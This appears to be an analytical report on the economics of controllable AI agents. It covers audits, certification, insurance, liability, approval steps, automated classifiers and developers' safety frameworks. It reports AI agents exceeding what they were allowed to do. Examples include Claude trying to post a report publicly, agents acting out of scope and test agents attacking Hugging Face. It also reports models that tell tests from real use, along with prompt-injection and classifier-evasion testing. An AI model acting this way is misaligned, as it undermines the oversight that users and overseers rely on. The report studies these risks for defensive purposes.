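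The same can happen with agents. Suppose half the agents on sale are controllable, each worth $100 to a buyer and costing $80 to supply. The other half are careless, each worth $40 and costing $30. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $70. That is less than a controllable agent costs to supply, so sellers of controllable agents leave the market. Buyers then realize that only careless agents remain and pay at most $40.

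If a $10 audit could identify the controllable agents, each would cost $90 in total and still be worth $100. The $10 difference is enough to bring them back to the market. Careless agents would still sell for up to $40, so the market would have two tiers.

The market would work without the audit if more than two-thirds of agents were controllable, because the average agent would then be worth over $80. If many more careless agents entered the market, the share could fall below that level and controllable agents could be driven out, even though every buyer prefers them. Standards could fall to the lowest level this way even without traders or any competition between buyers.

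Akerlof also gives a case in which trade stops completely, even though buyers value every car at 50% more than its owner does. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. At a price p, owners offer only cars of quality below p. These cars have an average quality of p/2 and are worth 0.75p to buyers on average, so nobody buys at any price.

An audit also has to be hard to cheat. If certified agents sell for $90, a careless seller who would otherwise get $40 gains $50 by passing. Paying $10 to try is worthwhile if the audit passes more than one in five careless agents. When all the careless sellers try, certified agents are worth less than $90 on average, and sellers of controllable agents leave the market again.

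### Trials and independent tests

A buyer can check an agent in several ways before and after buying it.

| Means | What it can show | Who pays at first |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | How control features work on the buyer's routine tasks | The buyer, in staff time |
| Independent test | How the agent behaves under attack or in unusual conditions | Usually the seller, sometimes a large buyer |
| Certificate | That an agent met a published list of requirements on a certain date | The seller |
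| Contract terms | How much the seller will stake on its claims | Both sides, in legal fees |
| Insurance | What an agent's risk looks like to a company that would pay for accidents | Whoever takes out the policy |
| Liability | Whether a defective product caused harm that has already happened | The injured person, until a claim succeeds |

In a trial, the office could give the agent a copy of its shared drive, add some files that only look like duplicates, and press stop halfway through. A seller would find it hard to fake the result. Trials work well for spending caps and approval steps because these are used often, so the buyer soon notices if one doesn't work.

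A buyer's own tests are bad at catching rare failures. A stop command that fails once in 100 attempts will work ten times in a row 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, the buyer would need 299 successful attempts in a row. A testing company can automate those attempts and share the results with thousands of buyers, which makes the check much cheaper for each of them.

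Independent testers can also attack the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document to see whether it makes a forbidden payment. They need to test the whole product. *Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, argues that assessing the base model alone can't establish whether an agent is under control. Control also depends on the agent's passwords, tools, spending limits and approval points.

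Agents that behave differently when tested are a harder problem. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a careless agent passes every test case it recognises as a test and half of the others. If it must pass ten cases in a row and recognises none of them, it succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. If it recognises 80% of cases, it succeeds 35% of the time, and the $10 audit in the example no longer keeps controllable agents on the market.

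Testers can avoid much of this problem when the control sits outside the model. If a separate machine stops the agent by cancelling its passwords, they can inspect and test that machine, and the agent's behaviour hardly affects the result. Caps, access limits and this kind of stop command are therefore easier to verify, which favours separate tiers. It is much harder to verify whether an agent will ask about a risk that nobody listed, so the lemons problem could still remove that quality from the market.

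### The AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC, which wrote the response to the Financial Stability Board, is a startup that launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Fortune (2025) described its aim as building insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, applies to individual agent products. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the seller's controls. AIUC runs its own technical tests, then reviews the material and issues the certificate.

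The July 2026 text separates core controls from optional ones. The features that make an agent controllable fall on both sides.

| Control feature | Treatment in AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| Spending cap | Core: limits on transactions and on how often the agent uses its tools |
| Access limit | Core: only the data and systems that the task needs |
| Action log | Core for basic activity, optional for full chains of actions and protection against tampering |
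| Stop command | Part of an optional requirement on user intervention |
| Approval step | Optional, for sensitive actions |

An agent can therefore be certified without giving its users an approval step or a stop command. The standard calls for sellers to plan for failures and gives the ability to freeze the system as an example, but that power belongs to the seller. An office that wants its own way to stop the agent has to check which optional parts the seller chose.

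The core controls are still useful evidence. AIUC-1 calls for outside experts to test at least every three months whether an agent can take unauthorised actions or reach restricted information. AIUC also sensibly recommends logging the agent's actions, permissions and approvals and treating its explanations as unverified, because a model's written reasoning may not match what it did.

The security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out several weaknesses. The seller decides which agent and tools the audit covers, so the certified version may differ from the one the office buys. The seller also chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available.

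Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and some ratings were too generous. AIUC's founders reply that accidents involving certified agents would cost AIUC money through its insurance business. That gives AIUC a reason to certify carefully, but only to the extent that it bears the losses. Traditional insurers backed its first policy for an AI agent, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), so they would presumably bear part of the losses.

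AIUC discloses its commercial interest and tells financial firms that a certificate should never replace their own judgment. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". If one popular test misses a fault, thousands of buyers could trust the same faulty agent.

The conflict of interest isn't unique to AIUC. Shipowners pay classification societies, whose records vary widely, and Illinois will make large AI developers pay for their own yearly audits. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues against letting developers choose their auditors and proposes requiring liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital on the assessment. Buyers could also pay the auditor jointly, though each would be tempted to let the others pay.

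### Contract terms

A seller can make its claims more believable by promising to pay if they turn out to be false. Akerlof lists guarantees among the remedies for the lemons problem because they move the risk from the buyer to the seller.

Suppose the seller in the earlier example guarantees to pay the buyer $250 if the stop command fails within a year. The command fails in 1% of controllable agents and 30% of careless ones. The guarantee costs the seller of a controllable agent $2.50 on average, a quarter of the price of the audit. It costs a careless seller $75 on average, more than the $70 that seller could make by passing off a $30 agent as a $100 one. Careless sellers therefore won't offer the guarantee, so buyers can tell which kind of agent is on sale by checking whether it comes with one.

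The guarantee is worth little if the seller goes bankrupt or if another clause in the contract limits the seller's liability. The two sides may also disagree about whether the command failed, so the buyer needs a log that neither the agent nor the seller can alter.

An opinion article in the Observer uses the 1995 collapse of Barings, a British bank, to make a similar point. Nick Leeson ran the bank's trading operation in Singapore and controlled the office that recorded his trades, which helped him conceal losses of about £827 million. The article argues that no agent should be able to alter the only authoritative record of its actions. It recommends that large buyers demand independent test results, access to evidence after an incident, and the right to suspend an agent while the seller fixes a problem.

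A ten-person office can't negotiate such terms with a large AI company. It may still benefit if banks and hospitals do so, because a seller that has built a reliable log for them can include it in the ordinary product at little extra cost. But large buyers could ask for terms that suit only them, or settle for weak ones because they don't want to report their own accidents. The Observer article acknowledges this second danger.

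### Insurers' exclusions and new policies

Insurers have a stronger reason than most buyers to find out whether an agent is controllable, because they pay when it isn't. But they face their own lemons problem. If careful offices expect to lose $100 a year and careless ones $900, an insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge about $500. The careful offices then cancel, and the premium rises toward $900. Akerlof explained the trouble Americans over 65 had buying medical insurance the same way.

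Many insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes their definition of generative AI, which covers any trained model that can create content such as text, images or code. That would include almost every office agent. A lawyer told Insurance Journal (2026) that by July, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. *The AI Coverage Gap*, published by her firm, Lathrop GPM, adds that some insurers now exclude every loss that involves AI.

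Despite these exclusions, cyber and professional-error policies may still pay for some losses involving AI, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026). But a blanket exclusion applies equally to controllable and careless agents, so it gives buyers no reason to pay for control and doesn't help them identify which agents are safe.

Insurance that depends on the agent's controls would do both. In February 2026 AIUC issued a policy to ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, covering financial losses from data leaks and from false statements by its agent. TBPN Digest, which bases its account on an interview with AIUC's chief executive, calls it the world's first insurance policy for an AI agent. The policy shows that some insurers will take the risk on certain terms, but not that an ordinary office could get similar cover at a reasonable price.

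Cyber insurance offers a precedent. According to the Observer article, insurers made multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) a condition of getting or renewing cover, and companies that wanted to stay insured then adopted it. The article gives no figures, so it's unclear how many would have done so anyway. It is also easier to check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication than whether its staff read the requests they approve.

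Insurers need to know how often controllable agents fail before they can charge less to insure them. Banks have pooled anonymous records of their operational losses since 2002 through ORX, an association they own, whose database now holds more than a million events. Insurers have nothing comparable for agents yet. Until they do, they may keep preferring exclusions, and buyers of controllable agents will get little or no discount.

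### Liability under the EU's revised directive

Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court can examine what happened. The prospect of paying damages gives sellers a reason to build working controls even if buyers can't check them in advance.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault. It now covers AI and other software, as Inside Privacy explains. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, and member states had until December 9 to change their laws to match.

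Many EU states were slow to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Until a state finishes, an injured person generally can't use the directive against a company.

The Directive addresses the verification problem by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence about how its product works and to present it in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume one, and the company then has to show otherwise. A reliable log makes that much easier, which gives companies a reason to keep one.

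The Directive compensates people rather than companies and excludes data used for professional purposes. A hobbyist whose agent destroys holiday photographs may have a claim, but an office that loses a client's contract this way has to rely on its agreement with the seller. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. In most member states, a company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the product. Developers of unpredictable models will probably try that defence.

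### When a legal minimum raises quality

If buyers can't verify control, a government can ban the sale and use of products that fall below a minimum safety standard. Economists have studied two ways such a standard affects the products above it.

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) makes the same assumption as Akerlof, that buyers see only average quality. Banning the worst products raises the average and therefore the price, which brings back better sellers who had left the market. In the earlier example, banning careless agents would let controllable ones sell for up to $100 again. The total gain from trade would rise from $500 to $1,000 for every 50 agents of each kind.

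A reliable $10 audit would also produce $1,000 and leave careless agents available to people who want something cheap. The case for a ban is stronger when audits are unreliable or careless agents hurt outsiders. Leland found that a minimum quality standard is most likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality and place little value on poor products, and sellers can improve quality cheaply. He also warned that an industry that sets its own standard may set it too high and keep out competitors.

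Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) assumes instead that buyers can see quality. As in Shaked and Sutton's work, two firms offer different qualities to avoid competing on price, but in Ronnen's model a better product costs more to develop. A minimum quality standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve, which brings its product closer to its rival's. The rival, whose product already exceeds the minimum, then improves it to restore some of the distance.

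The figures in the table are invented to illustrate this reasoning. A buyer who pays price p for quality q gains θq − p, where θ is the weight the buyer puts on quality and is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across buyers. Developing quality q costs q²/200 per potential buyer.

| Legal minimum | Quality of cheaper product | Quality of better product | Price of better product | Share of people who buy |
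|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 25.3 | 10.8 | 79% |
| 8 | 8.0 | 26.0 | 9.7 | 81% |
| 10 | Withdrawn | 25.0 | 12.5 | 50% |

A minimum of 8 improves both products, and the better one becomes cheaper because the firms compete harder on price. At a minimum of 10, the firm selling the cheaper product can't recover its development costs and leaves the market. The remaining firm raises its price, lowers its quality slightly and loses many of the poorer buyers. A helpful minimum can be only a little lower than a harmful one, and a government would have trouble finding the right level for a product that changes every few months.

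Stop commands suit a legal minimum fairly well, because nearly everyone would accept a better stop command and most of the cost is in developing it. Requiring approvals would take away the product that bidding firms use. The SEC avoided this mistake in Rule 15c3-5 by requiring automatic limits on trades.

Inspectors would also need a good test. If the law asks whether an agent has a stop command, a seller can meet the requirement with a command that only sends the model a message asking it to stop.

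## Reading what buyers of AI agents choose and what sellers offer

Most buyers of office agents have no legal minimum to rely on, so the settings they choose are good evidence of how much they value control. Those choices can also help test two claims behind the race-to-the-bottom prediction: that somebody will sell careless agents, and that adversarial buyers will prefer them. Surveys are weaker evidence, because respondents can say they value control without giving anything up for it.

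### How programmers supervise a coding agent

Software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells a coding agent called Claude Code that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. It draws on data from Claude Code, including a sample of 500,000 sessions, and on a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude.

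At that time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. The table compares new and experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action goes ahead without approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

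Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although the reasons for interrupting suggest that users may have been steering the work more than guarding against accidents. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

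The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

In the sample from other companies' agents, 80% of actions came from an agent with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of actions, and 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic's manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figure for human involvement is probably below 73%.

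People took part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which is close to Gwern's argument about bottlenecks. Most of these buyers were not in a contest, though. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where a programmer can run the result and see whether it works. Lawyers and doctors have no such quick test, so they may keep approving steps for longer.

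### Approvals that nobody reads

The figures on approval steps were less reassuring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported in August that users approved 97% of the agent's requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, had earlier quoted an approval rate of 93%.

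A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers to work in a special coding environment and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

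The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an office whose agent might delete a client's contract. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that customers can safely leave its agent running. But the result fits older research on Android phones, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how programmers decide whether to grant agents' requests. In that research, users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them.

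These rates change the result of the earlier example, in which an office's agent has 0.001 accidents per task without approvals. If staff catch only 13.6% of accidents, the accident rate with approvals is 0.000864 per task. Approvals are worth having only if an accident costs more than about $6,477, compared with $2,174 when staff caught nine in ten.

An automated check that blocks 89% of accidents while letting the agent finish all 100 tasks a day would leave 0.00011 accidents per task. This is better than inattentive approvals whatever an accident costs, and better than careful approvals unless an accident costs more than about $66,667. An office whose approvals are inattentive could therefore become safer by replacing them with the check.

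Approval requests seem to work better when they are rare and cover something worth reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed and 3% of its requests to take a single action. Many of those rejections probably reflected a preference for a different approach rather than fear of harm, but the users had at least read the plans. This supports the intermediate version in the worked example, where the agent asks only before payments and deletions.

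### A new default setting

Anthropic's replacement for constant approvals is called auto mode. It works in these steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting a folder.
2. A classifier, an automated system that sorts actions into safe and risky, checks whether the action is destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.
3. A safe action goes ahead without a request.
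4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals.

In one case at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

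Auto mode began as a research preview that administrators could turn off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. Enterprise customers kept manual approvals unless they opted in. Anthropic planned to change the enterprise default within about a month, but in late October it was still telling enterprise administrators that they would get an email before the change. Administrators can still turn auto mode off, or they can set one default for their whole organisation.

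So larger buyers got more time and stronger controls, as the separate-tiers view predicts. But for nearly everyone, the approval step is changing from the default into an option, as the race-to-the-bottom view predicts. Traders had little to do with this change. Anthropic's stated reasons are that users had stopped reading the requests and that tasks had become longer. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run at once. Hendrycks expected firms to drop their checks in much the same way after months without a correction, but he didn't foresee that sellers would replace them with an automated check.

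Whether ordinary buyers have lost control therefore depends on how good the check is. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells it. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approvals and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages aren't accident rates for ordinary work, because they cover only flagged sessions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built artificial attacks to defeat the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

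Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that automated checks are better than constant approvals but wants more independent confirmation of how well they work. He describes a harmful software package that poses as a routine step in running tests, and he can't see how any version of auto mode would stop it. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which this report calls an access limit.

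Buyers also can't easily see how the classifier reaches its decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner, who reviewed 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and an opaque automated review. An office that switches from approvals to automated review depends more on the seller, because it can judge whether a deletion is wrong but not whether the classifier will detect it.

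### Careless agents on sale

Careless agents are already on the market. Claude Code has a bypass mode that runs without permission requests, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar setting called Full Access. OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers, has even less oversight, because each user decides what it can access and no employer or administrator has to be involved. Anyone can also remove the trained safeguards from an open-weight model and build an agent on it.

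Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, but much office work doesn't need the best models. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) quotes the head of QBurst, an engineering company, who thinks most firms should use cheaper, less capable models and agents for now.

Unlike chips or ships, a single coding agent often has several levels of control, and a user can switch between them with a keystroke. A seller can therefore keep the strict setting at little cost, but a programmer at a cautious company can easily choose the loose one unless an administrator has locked the settings.

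Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test how much these settings matter when someone attacks the agent. The attacks used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each against the versions available in July 2026.

| Agent and setting | Automated check on actions | Attacks that succeeded |
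|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Yes | 0% |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | No | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | Yes | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | No | 19.03% |

Dropping the check more than tripled the success rate of attacks on Codex. But the base model mattered even more, since Claude Code without its check resisted more attacks than Codex with one. A buyer who compares only the settings could pick the less secure product.

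Anthropic paid for the comparison and published it, which is a reason to read the results with some caution. The testers used their own browser connection and left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared. On the other hand, the testers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, which should have favored Codex.

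### What the surveys measured

Press reports often suggest that most companies keep their agents under close supervision. Several of the figures come from questions about something else.

TechIntelPro's *Genpact & HFS Research* (2026) reported in April that nearly 80% of senior executives keep agents in supervised modes, where a human approves most actions. The research firm HFS and Genpact, which sells AI services, had surveyed 545 executives at very large companies. According to *Autonomy requires trust in AI* (Daher, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the chart behind that figure shows the highest level of autonomy each company was comfortable operating.

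| Highest comfortable level | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| No autonomy | 14% |
| Assisted execution | 34% |
| Supervised autonomy | 29% |
| Autonomy within one domain | 12% |
| Broad autonomy | 10% |

The "nearly 80%" is the sum of the first three rows. It measures what executives say they would accept, and they could have given any of those answers even if their companies used no agents. When asked in the same survey about the most advanced agents their companies had deployed or were developing, 34% named kinds that act with little or no human involvement.

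HFS ran a similar survey with Infosys, an IT services company. In *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*, Daher, Fersht and Biswas (2026) report how 505 decision makers described the current capability of their most advanced agent. 29% said it executes one task, and 31% said it handles multi-step logic, such as processing an invoice and routing it for approval. Business Standard repeated the report's finding that about 60% of companies' most advanced agents perform simple, rules-based tasks, and its explanation that these companies are "choosing reliability over reach". The answers don't show whether anyone can stop the agent, and a company may have a simple agent because it hasn't managed to build a better one.

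A question about sensitive data comes closer to measuring control. Of these companies, 12% trusted agents to use such data responsibly without narrow limits. Another 53% allowed access under clear rules for particular uses, 26% gave limited access with strict oversight, and 8% actively restricted it. Access limits therefore seem common in large companies, at least as stated policy.

Among the 6% that HFS calls pioneers, 59% were comfortable with agents using sensitive data, compared with 7% of the least advanced group. The comparison is partly circular, because HFS lists comfort with autonomous decisions among the typical characteristics of a pioneer. This weakens it as evidence that companies loosen control as they gain experience, much as programmers do.

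In the same survey, 25% of companies said that one of their main reasons for pursuing agents was that competitors were deploying them, which ranked eighth out of nine reasons. The most common reason, at 47%, was rethinking the business model. This is modest evidence against the idea that most buyers see themselves in a contest. But executives may not like to admit that they are copying a rival, and the 40% who said that customers or partners expected faster service may also have had competitors in mind.

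In *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026), "gone rogue" means that an agent broke company policy, intentions or expectations while still working within its technical limits. This includes doing something its owner had allowed but not wanted, which is very different from escaping its controls. The article used a survey that the polling company Harris carried out for Dataiku in July 2026. The survey covered 685 chief information officers in eight countries, according to Wprost's *AI-Agent sprawl*.

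In Britain, 53% reported an incident of this kind that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries. Another 48% caught the problem before it did damage, according to Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge*. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a comparable figure from a different survey.

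Dataiku sells software for managing AI, and it published the results on the day it launched a product for tracking agents. That is a reason to distrust the alarming tone of its headlines, but not necessarily the respondents' answers.

### Wanting control and paying for it

Many buyers favor control when they only have to state a preference. Jitterbit, a software vendor, reports in *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* that 47% of respondents called accountability, including security and audits, the most important factor in evaluating a tool. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or less important uses (Fortune, 2025). Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services sponsored that survey. Neither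 result shows how much money or speed buyers would give up for control.

A company that delays an agent loses the work the agent would have done. Frontier Enterprise's *3 in 4 data leaders worry about trust in AI agent deployments* reports on an earlier Harris survey for Dataiku, from August 2025, in which 52% of 812 senior data executives had delayed or blocked agents that they couldn't adequately explain. Only 19% always required agents to show their work before approval. Many companies, then, have accepted a large one-off loss for the sake of control, but not the small daily burden of always requiring agents to show their work.

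Prices could provide more evidence, but the clearest one has disappeared. Auto mode's classifier processes extra text for each action, and customers used to pay for it. In August Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on individual and team plans for this text, and it planned to do the same for business customers. A buyer's use of the check therefore no longer shows a willingness to pay for it. The change still helps small offices, because a seller has little to gain by leaving a free feature out of the cheap plan.

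Some companies have limited what their own staff can do. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely. About one in ten of its sessions since mid-May has included a blocked action. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. These examples show that such buyers exist, but Anthropic chose them to promote its product, so they may not be typical.

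There is much less evidence on what buyers do after an accident. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was one of several cases in the summer of 2026. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists others at Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, all involving models that went beyond what their testers intended. In September, Business Standard reported, based on interviews and the earlier HFS survey, that companies were restricting what agents could do and which systems they could reach. Comparing the same companies' agent settings before and after an accident would provide far better evidence.

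Many companies couldn't stop a misbehaving agent quickly. Only 10% of the information officers in Dataiku's 2026 survey said they could reliably find and contain one everywhere it was running within one or two hours. In Britain, 68% would need more than a day, and only 49% had been able to reconstruct what an offending agent did. Such a company might have a working stop command for every agent but not know where all the agents are. According to Wprost, 84% of respondents said that employees were creating agents faster than the IT department could manage them.

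A company can lose control of its agents by letting each department set up its own. Careless rivals didn't cause this problem, and a seller's approval step won't help with it, but a list of every agent and its passwords would.

### Traders and armed forces

The evidence that careless agents win the adversarial segment is much weaker than the evidence that they exist. The closest thing to direct evidence is a group of actions, recorded in Anthropic's February study, in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit. Claude rated each group of actions in the study from 1 to 10 for risk of harm and for autonomy, meaning how independently of human instructions the agent worked.

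| What the agent does | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trades cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sends meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Watches email and alerts staff to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Retrieves patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Trading was among the most autonomous uses, as the race-to-the-bottom argument predicts. But sending meeting reminders, which isn't competitive, scored almost the same. In these four cases, autonomy follows the risk of the task at least as closely as it follows competition, and people seem willing to leave an agent alone when its mistakes look likely to do little harm.

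The scores also don't show whether the trading agent had a spending cap or a stop command. Anthropic couldn't tell whether any of the trades were real. Traders with the most to gain from speed probably wouldn't send every decision to a general-purpose language model.

Large financial firms appear more cautious. In the Infosys survey, 24% of the financial companies named markets and trading as their leading use of agents. HFS describes those agents as monitoring markets, analysing signals and writing trade or risk reports, while someone else makes the trades. The SEC's rule also requires automatic limits on share trading in the United States, so careless agents can't lawfully take over that whole market.

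The company surveys didn't cover armed forces, and military buyers have good reasons to keep their settings secret. Gwern noted that military planners had discussed weapons that people could only audit afterwards, which is evidence of interest but not of purchases. The claim is plausible for fast contests but so far unproven for the agent market.

### Tiers of access are a different matter

Some of the best-known AI products come in tiers that determine who can get help with dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share a model but differ in safeguards or access, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a public form and a restricted one. These tiers are good evidence that a developer can sell different versions of one base model, something chipmakers found much more expensive to do with chips. But the tiers have little to do with stop commands, so they don't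 show whether a buyer can interrupt the agent.

The two kinds of tier can combine in any way, as these examples show.

| | Agent asks before important actions | Agent runs unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Public version of a model | An office assistant that tidies a shared drive | A hobbyist's coding agent in bypass mode |
| Less restricted version | A bank's security team that approves each test attack on its own systems | OpenAI's test agents before they reached Hugging Face |

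A bank's security team that uses a less restricted model to run test attacks probably wants a faster stop command than a hobbyist does, because a test attack that goes wrong could shut down the bank. Counting the customers who have access to such a model therefore can't measure demand for careless agents.

The same buyer may also want both levels of control. A software company can let an agent write test code all night but require a person to approve any change to the system its customers use. Anthropic similarly advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though auto mode is now the default. Surveys that put each company into a single category don't capture this, because the answer will depend on which of the company's agents the respondent has in mind.

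## Reading whether developers' safety rules follow the least cautious rival

The companies that train base models decide how much testing a new model needs before release and whether to stop training when something goes wrong. Many publish their rules for these decisions in a safety framework. If each company loosens its framework whenever a less careful rival gets ahead, all of them will end up near the lowest standard, and sellers will have to build office agents on models developed under those looser rules.

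Two companies can loosen their rules in the same year without either copying the other. To show that one followed, we need evidence that the less careful company moved first and the other responded. The reasons companies gave at the time help, but a company that wants to save money has an incentive to blame its competitors.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the rules for its most dangerous models. In April 2025, the company added a clause about competitors. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarises the clause, saying the company "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

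OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

That last condition limits how far two companies could lower each other's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10 and a rival's score 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 but not to 2. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't use OpenAI's drop as a reason to go lower, because OpenAI would still be more careful. But only the condition about overall risk might prevent a drop as large as the one from 8 to 3, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

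When the clause about rivals appeared, Fortune reported criticism of it. Critics also objected that OpenAI had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary, a change the clause doesn't explain.

OpenAI has since published a separate document on its legal obligations, in which it calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that another revision was coming. OpenAI's own agents had caused the Hugging Face incident, so a rival's carelessness didn't trigger this revision.

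Anthropic went further than OpenAI by withdrawing a promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind.

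Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped this pledge on February 24. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models.

This is the race-to-the-bottom argument, used to justify company policy. Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected a careless rival to get ahead, but it added that this had not yet happened.

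Anthropic also had reasons that would apply without competitors. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold. It also cited a RAND report's judgment that the strictest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible". Even a company with no rivals would have struggled to keep a promise that depended on such security.

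Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Google DeepMind has its own safety framework, but its chief executive's remark is about the pace of development and doesn't show that the company has lowered any safeguard.

### What Anthropic promised instead

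Some promises in the new policy depend on competitors. The table lists them as of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
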